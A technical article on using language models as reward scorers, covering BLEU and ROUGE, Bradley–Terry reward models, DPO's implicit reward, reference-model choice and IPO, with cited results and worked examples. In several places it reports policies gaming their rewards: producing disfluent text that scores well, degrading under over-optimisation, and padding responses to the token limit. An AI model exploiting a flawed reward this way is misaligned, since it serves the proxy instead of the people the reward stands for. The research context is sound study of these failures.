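# Using a preference-trained language model as a reward scorer

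## From hand-built metrics to scores taken from a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Developers train the model first on a large body of text and then, in most cases, on preferences. People, or other models standing in for them, compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training makes responses like the marked one more probable. If preference training made a response more probable, the response probably resembles what the labellers liked, so the size of the change can serve as a score. A model used this way is one kind of scorer, which is any model or formula that gives a response a number for its quality.

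Such numbers are needed above all for reinforcement learning. The policy (the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt) writes a response, a reward function gives it a number, and the training algorithm changes the model's weights to make responses with high numbers more likely. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, write the aim as maximising the expected value of r(x, y), where x is a prompt and y is the policy's response. Training measures quality only through r, so a flaw in r becomes a flaw in the trained model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the reward in this kind of training as at best a proxy for the real objective. A program can often check the result of a sum or a piece of code, but no program can check whether a summary is good. The earliest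 substitute was to compare the summary with one a person had written.

### Counting shared words

BLEU, a metric for machine translation from 2002, rests on the idea that a translation is good to the extent that it is close to a professional one. As Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, explain it, the metric looks at n-grams, meaning runs of n consecutive words, for n from 1 to 4. For each n it takes p_n, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference translation. A repeated n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in any single reference, so a candidate gains nothing by saying "the" twenty times. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a penalty for brevity:

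BLEU = BP · exp(¼ (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄))

BP is 1 if the candidate, of length c, is longer than the closest reference, of length r, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise.

Lin's *ROUGE* followed in 2004 with metrics for summaries. ROUGE-N measures recall instead of precision, as the share of the reference's n-grams that also appear in the candidate. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. When recall and precision have equal weight, ROUGE-L is twice the length of that series divided by the combined length of the two texts.

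Take Lin's example sentence, "police killed the gunman", as the reference, and two candidates:

| Candidate | Words shared in order | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "officers shot the attacker dead" | 1 ("the") | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0 |
| "the gunman killed police" | 2 ("the gunman") | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The candidate that reports the event correctly scores lower on all three counts than the one that reverses it, because the metrics give no credit for synonyms and give substantial credit for the right words even when they are in the wrong roles.

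Researchers had evidence for trusting these metrics anyway. Papineni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and monolingual English speakers' ratings of sentences translated from Chinese. But that figure compares averages over 50 sentences for five translators, three of them machines and two human. Averaging largely cancels out mistakes on single sentences, but a reward has to rank individual responses to the same prompt, so its mistakes don't cancel out. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) tested ROUGE at that level on 2,500 summaries with human ratings and found that it could hardly identify the ones people liked, although it does well at comparing whole systems.

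By then, many papers had used BLEU and ROUGE as rewards. Gehrmann (2025) recounts in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that the policies learned to produce text that scored well but was not fluent. Researchers added hand-written rewards to fix this, then moved to metrics that compare meaning instead of words.

### Learning the score from choices

The alternative is to fit the reward directly to human judgement. People struggle to give consistent scores on an absolute scale, as Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials, so labellers usually choose between responses instead. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better.

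To get from choices to numbers one needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response is the logistic function σ of the difference in reward:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. These predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes none of them. The pairs therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a score, or whether a good response to one prompt is better than a good response to another.

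Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) put this into practice with an explicit reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They took a language model that could already summarise and added an output layer that returns a single number. They then trained it to minimise −log σ(r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse)) over their preference pairs. The loss is small when the response marked as better scores well above the other.

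A reward model has seen only a narrow band of text, and a policy in training soon writes outside it. Both OpenAI teams therefore kept a copy of the model as it stood before this stage of training, the reference model (not to be confused with the reference texts that BLEU and ROUGE need), and charged the policy for moving away from it:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives the response, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. If training has made a response ten times as probable, the logarithm of the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers the reward by 0.23. The average of this logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The next section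 uses the same log-ratio, with its sign changed, as a score.

### Word overlap against learned rewards

Stiennon and colleagues ran what became the standard comparison of ROUGE with learned reward models. They used Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its author, and collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries. ROUGE agreed with the labellers about 57% of the time when both summaries came from models without preference training. When both came from the policy trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance. The learned reward models agreed with the labellers 62% of the time on these pairs.

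They also optimised each score using best-of-n sampling, which draws n summaries from a model of 1.3 billion parameters and keeps the one with the highest score. They repeated this with larger n, up to 2,048. The method takes a lot of compute, but it compares the scores fairly because only the ranking matters, so differences in scale cannot affect the result. When they selected by ROUGE, quality as judged by labellers peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the learned rewards. Policies optimised heavily against an early learned reward model also got worse, until its scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

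ROUGE is likely to fail in this setting because it measures how closely a summary matches a reference text, and a closer match is no longer an improvement once the policy writes better than the reference. In 61% of comparisons, labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the Reddit posters' own, which served as the references.

Five years later Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, repeated the exercise for long answers to questions and instructions. The answers averaged 185 words. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, four times, each time with a different reward. Two of the rewards, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, are metrics that compare a response with a reference answer. BERTScore does so using the vectors a language model computes for the words in each text.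 The third, GRM-llama-3B, is an explicit reward model trained on preference pairs. The fourth, PrefBERT, is the paper's own proposal, a small model that takes a reference answer and the response and predicts the mark a human would give, from 1 to 5. GPT-4 then rated the trained models' responses. Four of the paper's authors also rated responses to 150 prompts, with the model names hidden.

| Reward used in training | Rated 4 or 5 by GPT-4 | Rated 4 or 5 by people | Mean length in words |
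|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.2% | 37.8% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 40.7% | 41.7% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 47.9% | 41.5% | 180 |
| GRM-llama-3B | 71.6% | 31.7% | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 70.7% | 51.0% | 258 |

Training on the two metrics did little to improve human ratings and somewhat lowered GPT-4's. An example from the paper, a prompt asking for 66 words, suggests why. Human raters gave a 688-word response a 1 and a 58-word response a 4, but the ROUGE-L scores were 0.06 and 0.08. Li and colleagues suspect that such small differences make too weak a training signal. This may not fully explain the result, because their algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the mean reward of a group of responses and divides by its spread. This puts small differences on the same scale as large ones, so if the metrics rank responses almost arbitrarily, the policy trains on noise.

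The GRM-llama-3B result is evidence against the conclusion that learned rewards work better. Its reward rose with length, and the policy was soon writing up to the token limit. GPT-4 favored the resulting responses, but people did not. The human raters ranked PrefBERT best, but they were also its inventors. PrefBERT's figures are also inconsistent, because its overall score of 51% is lower than its score on each of the three datasets (60%, 55% and 55%), and an average can't be lower than every value in it. The exact margin is therefore unreliable, though the ordering is believable.

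*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), published the same year as this paper and sharing an author with it, provides evidence on the other side. It compared BLEU's choices with those of real users on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' responses. On 889 prompts, BLEU with five reference answers from strong language models agreed with the users 74.2% of the time. An explicit reward model with 8 billion parameters agreed 76.7% of the time. For one with 27 billion, the paper gives 75.6% in one place and 77.6% in another. Always picking the longer response reaches 65.1%, so the scores are better judged by their margin over that baseline, which is about nine points for BLEU and about twelve for the 8-billion-parameter model.

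BLEU also worked as a training reward. Training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and BLEU as the reward raised its average score on four benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 for the 8-billion-parameter reward model and 35.3 for random rewards. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the reward model had a larger lead over BLEU, 36.2 to 33.8. Two co-authors compared 120 pairs of outputs from the 7B models. One judged the BLEU-trained model's output at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. These shares include ties, so they support the claim that the outputs were comparable, but not that the BLEU-trained model's were better.

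Word overlap was nearly useless in one study and nearly as good as a reward model in the other, probably because the reference answers and starting models differed. Li and colleagues began with a model that already followed instructions, and their references included casual Reddit answers. Plain imitation of those references gave the worst policy in their human evaluation, with 13% of answers rated 4 or 5, so the references were probably worse than what the model could already write. Chang and colleagues mostly began with raw pretrained models, which could improve a lot by moving towards a competent answer. Their agreement figures also suggest that the quality of the references matters. BLEU agreed with users more than 72% of the time when the single reference came from a strong model, but only 60.9% of the time, below the length baseline, when it came from a model of half a billion parameters.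 The link to training results is weaker, with a correlation of 0.34 across a handful of reference-writing models.

On this reading, most of the judgement comes from the reference answer, and BLEU only measures how close a response is to it. That can work for prompts where somebody has supplied a good answer. It works badly in mathematics, where two equivalent expressions may share few symbols, and it cannot score a response to a new prompt that has no reference.

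### What the scorer is meant to reproduce

A learned scorer's target function is the fixed objective behind the preferences it was trained on. The term covers two quite different situations, and Ziegler and colleagues worked in both.

One experiment used a known function as its objective. The researchers trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and used its log-odds that a text is positive as the true reward. An artificial labeller then always chose the continuation with the higher true reward. With 20,000 to 60,000 such choices, optimizing a learned reward raised the true reward nearly as much as optimizing the function directly. The researchers could make this comparison because the function returns a value for any text, including text the learned scorer was not trained on. Because the labeller always picked the higher value, its choices showed which of two continuations was better but not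 by how much.

In their other experiments the objective was human preference, which nobody can write down and people reveal only through their choices. Checking a scorer against it means sampling new responses, asking people to choose between them, and counting how often the scorer ranks the chosen response higher. This share, called pairwise accuracy, is always measured on a sample. It also has a ceiling below 100% because people disagree. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons.

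Labellers' choices also don't always reflect the quality the researchers wanted to measure. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation policies learned to copy whole sentences from the article, and labellers rated them highly, perhaps because some of them checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. A scorer can reproduce such choices perfectly and still fail to measure that quality.

A language model can be used to score a response in three ways. An explicit reward model has an added output layer that returns one number. The implicit reward needs no new layer and is β times the log of the ratio between the probability that the preference-trained policy gives the response and the probability that the reference model gives it. A model can also read the response and state a verdict in words, such as a mark out of ten. Raw probability, without preference training or a reference model, is a poor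 substitute for any of these. Stiennon and colleagues tried using the log-probability of their supervised models as a score, and on summaries from the feedback-trained policy it agreed with labellers no more than half the time.

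## How preference training stores a reward in the model's probabilities

The penalty from the last section lowers a response's reward by β times the log of its probability ratio, π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). If a policy balances reward and penalty optimally, the reward left after the penalty is the same for every response to a prompt. Otherwise, moving some probability to a response with more left over would raise the average. Each response's reward therefore equals its penalty plus a constant for that prompt, so we can calculate the reward, up to that constant, from the probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) builds a training method, DPO, on this fact.

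### From the penalised objective to the DPO loss

For a single prompt x, the quantity to maximise is the average, over the policy's responses, of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The best policy has a simple form. Take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(r(x, y)/β), and divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

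Taking logarithms and rearranging turns this into a formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The same formula also proves that π\* is the best policy. Replacing r in the objective with this formula cancels the reference probabilities and leaves β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π\* are identical.

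Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it expensive even to estimate for a language model. DPO gets around this because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears on both sides of the gap and cancels. What remains is a prediction about labellers' choices that contains nothing but the probabilities from two language models, and training can fit it directly by minimising

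−log σ( β log [π(y_better|x) / π_ref(y_better|x)] − β log [π(y_worse|x) / π_ref(y_worse|x)] )

This is the loss that Stiennon and colleagues used for their explicit reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the number from the output layer. The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference model, so every score starts at zero. Each training pair then raises the probability of the better response relative to that of the worse one, with a weight that depends on how wrong the current scores are. The weight is 0.95 if the worse response scores 3 higher and 0.05 if it scores 3 lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

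### An example with three responses

Take a prompt with only three possible responses, A, B and C, and set β to 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.97 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 2.793, and dividing each entry by Z gives the optimal probabilities. Each log-ratio in the last column is the reward minus log Z, which is 1.03, so the log-ratios differ from each other by exactly as much as the rewards do.

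B is a better response than A, but its score is slightly negative because training lowered its probability from 0.300 to 0.292. The three probabilities have to add up to 1, so C's large gain lowered both A's and B's. A negative score therefore doesn't mean that a response is bad.

With β at 0.5, the penalty is weaker and the optimum moves further from the reference model, to about 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801. The log-ratios are now 2 apart, and multiplying them by 0.5 restores the gaps of 1. Leaving β out does not affect the ranking, but it does affect any measure that uses the size of the gap. For example, *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models with a measure of confidence that applies the logistic function to the difference between two scores. Scores twice as far apart would make the same scorer look much more confident.

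### What the missing constant costs

The constant β log Z(x) cancels when comparing responses to the same prompt, but it differs between prompts. Suppose a second prompt has the same reference probabilities, and all three of its responses have a reward of 5. The optimal policy is then the reference model itself, so all three responses score 0. Response C to the first prompt scores higher, at 0.97, although its reward is only 2. Ranking responses across prompts by the implicit reward can therefore put them in the wrong order even when training has worked perfectly.

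Because the score includes a constant that differs from prompt to prompt, a developer can't reliably remove the worst responses in a dataset by dropping those that score below a fixed threshold. The score also doesn't show which prompts a model handles badly. A developer can still compare two systems' average scores on the same set of prompts, since the constants cancel when one average is subtracted from the other.

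The constant β log Z(x) is a kind of average reward of the reference model's responses, with extra weight on the best of them. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) calls it the soft value, a term from reinforcement learning. In the example it is 1.03, while the plain average of the rewards is 0.7. The implicit reward measures how far a response's reward exceeds the soft value, so a score of 0.97 means the response is better than what the reference model tends to write for that prompt.

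Explicit reward models have the same problem, because their training pairs don't determine the level of the scores for each prompt either. The model still outputs a number for every prompt, but the level of that number depends on how the network happens to generalise. Developers often shift the scores so that they average zero over a dataset, but this sets one level for the whole dataset and doesn't make scores comparable between prompts.

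### Which rewards a policy can represent

The implicit reward is restricted in a way that an explicit reward model's score is not, because the policy's probabilities must add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this restriction loses no generality. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, so that r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x). Equivalent rewards predict the same choices under the Bradley–Terry model. They also have the same optimal policy, because adding f(x) to the reward multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, which dividing by Z(x) removes.

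The theorem then says that if the reference model gives every response a probability above zero, and β is positive, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

for some policy π. To find that member, start from any reward in the class and subtract its own β log Z(x). There cannot be a second one. If two policies gave equivalent rewards, one would equal the other multiplied by exp(f(x)/β), and since the probabilities of both add up to 1, that factor has to be 1.

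The reference model must give every possible response a nonzero probability because the optimal policy reweights those probabilities. If a response had zero probability under the reference model, no finite reward could raise it, and the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's would be undefined.

The theorem also works in the other direction, so any policy π is the optimal policy for the reward β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. One can therefore take any two language models that read the same tokens, compute the log-ratio, and call it a reward, even if neither model was trained on preferences. Getting such a score from a model is no evidence that the score reflects what labellers wanted.

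### When training recovers the reward exactly

The theorem guarantees only that the right policy exists. For DPO to find it, the model must be able to represent any distribution over responses, the labellers' choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data must cover all the responses, and training must reach the minimum of the loss. Real training runs meet none of these conditions fully.

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible combinations of prompt and response, so it can't set each probability separately. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then finds the implicit reward, among those the model can express, whose predicted choices are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data. If the model can't express the true reward, the reward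 DPO finds depends on which pairs people happened to compare.

They show how badly this can go using a policy with a single parameter, θ, and three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy gives the responses probabilities in the proportions e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising the first response's probability lowers the second's. The reference model has θ = 0, which makes all three equally likely. Suppose nearly all the comparisons in the data are between the first and third responses. The first is better, so training increases θ until the gap between their scores is close to its true value of 1. This puts the second response's score about 1 below the third's, when it should be 2 above. The best response ends up with the lowest score, and the policy's average reward falls below the reference model's. This happens even with unlimited data, no labelling errors and perfect optimisation.

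If the data consist mostly of comparisons between the first response and the second, θ becomes negative and the best response scores highest, but the worst response then scores higher than the middling one. No value of θ ranks all three correctly, so no dataset could make this policy a fully correct scorer.

Gopalan and colleagues built the example to fail, and it does not show how large the error is in a model with billions of parameters. They also tested a corrected loss, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable correction to each training response's score. After training on one preference dataset, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on another, RewardBench 2, was 32% higher than the starting model's with AuxDPO and 14% higher with DPO. That fits their account, but they measured how often the trained model gave the better response higher logits (the raw outputs behind its probabilities), which is not a test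 of the implicit reward.

Labellers' choices can depart from the Bradley–Terry model in a simple way if some of the labels are random. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a formula for this. If a share γ of the labels are coin flips, DPO fits

σ(fitted gap) = (1 − γ) · σ(true gap) + γ/2

With γ at 0.1, a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.89, a gap of 3 to 2.28, and a gap of 6 to 2.90. The better response in each pair still scores higher, but the fitted gaps no longer add up. For three responses with true rewards of 0, 3 and 6, the two smaller fitted gaps sum to 4.56, but the fitted gap between the first and last responses is 2.90. No set of scores can match all three gaps, so training produces a compromise. The paper claims that a separate reward model avoids most of this error if it is large enough. This claim assumes that some setting of the reward model's parameters comes very close to the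 true reward, but even if one does, training on the same noisy labels may not find it.

When labels have no randomness, like those from Ziegler and colleagues' artificial labeller, the better response wins every comparison. The loss −log σ(gap) then keeps falling as the gap grows and has no minimum at any finite value. Training widens the gap for as long as it runs, so the size of the final score depends more on the number of steps and the learning rate than on the reward. Real preference data come close to this whenever each pair has only one label.

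Gaps in the data leave some scores undetermined. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, if the labellers only ever compared A with B, a perfect fit requires only that B score 1 higher than A. A policy can meet that requirement whether it gives C a probability of 0.9 or 0.01. The loss is the same in both cases, but C scores 4.1 above A in the first and 2.7 below A in the second. A language model has far more possible responses than anyone could label, so for nearly all of them the score depends on how the network generalises from the labelled pairs. For the same reason, DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair, as long as the worse one falls further.

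Training may not get close enough to the minimum for the implicit reward to match an explicit one, so the two have to be compared by experiment. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) trained both kinds of scorer on the same summary comparisons, in the same order, with three model sizes and four random seeds. The implicit reward was less accurate on held-out pairs at every size. One suggested reason is that a difference between two log-probabilities is harder to optimise than the output of a single layer. Another is that the explicit model's loss acts only on the final token, whereas DPO's acts on every token. On the *RM-Bench* (2024) test, however, DPO models did better than explicit reward models trained on the same datasets. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) accept that the two rewards agree in the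 limit, but they measured a difference under distribution shift, which a later section covers.

### Computing the score

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Scoring a response takes one forward pass through the trained policy and one through the reference model, both on the prompt followed by the response. Each pass gives the log-probabilities of the response tokens, which add up to that model's log-probability for the whole response. The score is the trained policy's sum minus the reference model's sum, multiplied by β.

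Suppose the sums are −118 for the policy and −131 for the reference model. The difference is 13, and multiplying it by β gives the score. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default, which gives 1.3 here, and to 0.5 for summarisation. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, leaves out β, which doesn't affect its results because it only ranks responses.

The main practical difficulty is holding two models in memory. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) points out that one can instead run the models one at a time, saving the first model's log-probabilities before loading the second.

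The score is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is sensitive to the choice of reference model. The right reference is the checkpoint used in the DPO loss, which is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate example responses) and just before preference training. When Rafailov and colleagues had no such checkpoint for a dataset, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the better response from each pair, so that the reference model would at least resemble the source of the responses.

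Any other reference adds a second term to the score:

β log [π / π_other] = β log [π / π_ref] + β log [π_ref / π_other]

The added term measures how the two reference models differ and doesn't depend on labellers' preferences. When Lambert and colleagues tried a similar model with a different base as the reference, accuracy fell to about chance. They also found that developers of some released DPO models don't clearly say which reference they used.

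A user can easily load the wrong reference model by accident. Shamima's *Exploring DPO's Implicit Reward* describes a case involving adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train while the original model stays fixed. A common training library obtains the reference model by switching the adapter off. This is correct if the fine-tuned weights are already merged into the original model, but if they are in the adapter, switching it off returns the raw pretrained model. The program runs without an error, but every score is different. The scores then include an added term that captures everything supervised fine-tuning changed, so a response scores higher just by resembling the fine-tuning examples.

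Some researchers deliberately use a different reference. When DPO runs in rounds, each starting from the model the last one produced, the log-ratio against the original base model sums the changes from every round and any earlier fine-tuning. The log-ratio against the previous round's model contains only the latest change. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) computes its implicit reward against the base model, while the standard DPO loss uses the previous round's model. To make the reward and the loss more consistent, its method selects one of these two references for the loss separately for each pair.

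*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* compared two reference models in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where the scorer keeps training alongside the policy. Replacing the fixed fine-tuned model with the policy that wrote the current batch of responses raised average accuracy from 15.2% to 16.7% for Qwen3-0.6B, and from 3.8% to 4.8% for Llama3.2-1B. The gains and the models are both small, and the results don't justify changing the reference of a finished DPO model, because its weights were fitted to one particular reference.

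### Scoring without the reference model

If the reference model is unavailable, the simplest substitute is to set its probability to 1 for every response. The score is then β log π(y|x), and the derivation shows exactly what is wrong with it:

β log π(y|x) = r(x, y) + β log π_ref(y|x) − β log Z(x)

The last term is still the same for all responses to a prompt, but the middle term varies between them. Responses to which the reference model already assigned high probability get a bonus, whatever their quality. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) writes the implicit reward with and without a reference model, but the version without one is correct only if the training objective also had none.

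In the three-response example, ranking by probability alone happens to give the correct order, because the optimal probabilities rise in the same order as the rewards. If the reference probabilities are instead 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with the same rewards, the optimal policy becomes 0.353, 0.274 and 0.373, and ranking by probability puts the worst response above the middle one. The log-ratios are −0.68, 0.32 and 1.32, which is the correct order.

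Each additional token adds a negative number to a response's total log-probability, so a response of 200 tokens usually has a much lower total than one of 100. The reference model's total falls with length in much the same way, so subtracting it from the trained model's total removes most of the effect.

Lambert and colleagues measured the loss for 14 models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. Accuracy was between 70% and 82% with the reference model and between 60% and 67% without it. The drop for a single model ranged from 4.5 to 18 points. Four of the models show the pattern:

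| Model | With reference | Without | Change on Chat | Change on Chat Hard | Change on Safety | Change on Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.2% | 64.2% | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B | 78.8% | 62.9% | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 75.4% | 64.5% | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 71.3% | 66.8% | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |

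All 14 models lost accuracy on Safety, where the scorer often has to rank a refusal above a harmful answer, and on Chat Hard, which contains trick questions. On Reasoning, most changed little and several improved. Much of that category pairs working code with a buggy version that differs by a token or two. The two versions are almost the same length, and a competent model probably assigns the buggy one a lower probability even before preference training, so the reference model's bonus favors the correct response.

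The three Qwen models are the exception on Chat, where dropping the reference raised their accuracy by 25 to 36 points, from between 54% and 62%. Their developers said only that they had used DPO, so the benchmark may have paired them with the wrong reference. But the same reference improved their accuracy by about 30 points on Chat Hard and Safety, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

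*RM-Bench* tested DPO models trained on four different preference datasets. Without the reference model, their accuracy was between 44.6% and 54.4%, no better than guessing. Dividing the score by length does not help either. *SimPO* (2024) cites a finding that, even after extensive preference training, DPO-trained models rank pairs more or less at random by average log-probability per token. *SimPO* instead proposes a training loss that uses this average as the reward from the start, so neither training nor scoring needs a reference model.

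## What the choice of training loss does to the score

In economics, a utility function gives every option a number, and a person who follows it picks the option with the highest number. Preference training works in reverse, by fitting numbers that would explain the choices labellers made. These numbers are the implicit reward. It is a utility only in the limited sense that it estimates what the choices favour, up to an unknown constant for each prompt. How much the numbers mean beyond their order depends on the training loss. DPO's loss is one of several in common use, and each produces a different score.

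To keep the formulas short, write s(y) for the log-ratio log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. DPO's implicit reward is then β · s(y).

### Why yes-or-no labels lose the scale

Suppose the target function is a known formula that gives three responses the values 0.10, 0.85 and 0.90. An artificial labeller that always picks the higher value marks 0.90 as better than 0.85, and 0.85 as better than 0.10. The first difference is one-fifteenth of the second, but both comparisons get the same label. The labels would also be the same if the values were 1, 2 and 300. With enough labels, a scorer can recover the order of the responses but not the distances between their values.

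Labels with some randomness carry information about the size of the gap between two rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that wins a share p of comparisons has a reward log [p / (1 − p)] higher than its rival's. Winning 90% of the time implies a gap of 2.20, winning 99% implies 4.60, and winning every time implies no finite gap. The more often people pick the worse of two responses, the closer the two rewards are. A fixed function always picks the same response, so its labels show only which one it scores higher. A developer who can query the function could restore the missing information by drawing each label at random, with the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the difference in values, but would need many more labels to estimate the frequencies.

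When the better response always wins, DPO widens the gap for as long as training runs, but more and more slowly. If the gap were a single number trained by gradient descent, each tenfold increase in training after the early steps would add about 2.3 to it. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove that β, the weight of the penalty for leaving the reference model, doesn't stop this. A larger β only slows the approach to the same extreme solution.

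The proof assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy can set each response's probability separately. The loss then reaches its minimum when every worse response has zero probability and every better one has a probability above zero. A policy can meet that condition while putting nearly all of its probability on responses nobody has labelled. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the better response's score is capped, and the gap between the two scores can grow without limit only if the worse response's score keeps falling. A very low score may therefore reflect little more than a lost comparison and long training.

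Fisch and colleagues also analyse a toy policy in which a response's probability depends only on how often each word occurs in it. When DPO trains this policy on one pair, probability moves away from the chosen response and towards a string that repeats the word that most distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one. If the policy started as a copy of the reference model, that string scores at least as high as the chosen response. Real language models take word order into account, so the example illustrates a risk but doesn't show how often it occurs.

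### IPO: a fixed target for the gap

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces DPO's loss with a squared error:

( s(y_better) − s(y_worse) − 1/(2τ) )²

Here τ weights the penalty for moving away from the reference model, as β does in DPO. When τ is 0.1, the target gap is 5, and training shrinks a gap of 8 as strongly as it widens a gap of 2.

Training with IPO gives a score, τ · s(y), that measures a response's chance of winning rather than a Bradley–Terry reward. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the derivation. IPO maximises the probability that the policy's response beats one drawn from a fixed distribution μ, minus the usual penalty. The best policy has the same form as DPO's, but the reward is replaced by w(y), the response's average chance of winning against responses from μ. So τ · s(y) equals w(y) plus a constant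 for the prompt. Because w(y) lies between 0 and 1, the values of τ · s(y) for two responses to the same prompt can differ by at most 1.

For a single pair that many people label, and that shares no response with any other pair, one can work out the gap at which each loss is lowest:

| Share of labels for the better response | Gap in β · s under DPO | Gap in τ · s under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
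| 90% | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | no limit | 0.50 |

IPO's gap is the share of labels favoring one response minus one half, so it stays finite. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment on an artificial choice problem in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. But a finite gap can still be wrong, because when a fixed function supplies the labels, every pair has the same target, whether the function scores the two responses 0.05 or 0.75 apart.

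IPO's score for a response also depends on which responses it was compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the best policy as an explicit function of the preference probabilities, the reference model and μ, the distribution from which the compared responses were drawn. Take three responses with Bradley–Terry rewards of 0, 3 and 6. If μ gives all three equal probability, their scores are evenly spaced, 0.32 apart. If μ puts almost all its probability on the worst response, the middle one scores about 0.45 above it, but the best scores only about 0.05 above the middle one, because both beat the worst nearly every time.

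With IPO, extra evidence for a preference can shrink the score gap it should confirm. Fisch and colleagues consider a dataset in which B beats A and C beats B, with a target gap of 1 for each pair. IPO scores C two units above A. Adding a comparison in which C beats A, which agrees with the existing data, reduces that gap to 1.33 because the new pair also has a target of 1. The order stays the same, but the size of an IPO score is a poor guide to the strength of a preference.

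The guarantee also applies only to the log-ratio. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can fit a pair perfectly under IPO and still give the worse response the higher probability. This happens whenever the reference model favoured the worse response by a factor of more than exp(1/(2τ)), which is about 148 when τ is 0.1.

### Adding the strength of a preference

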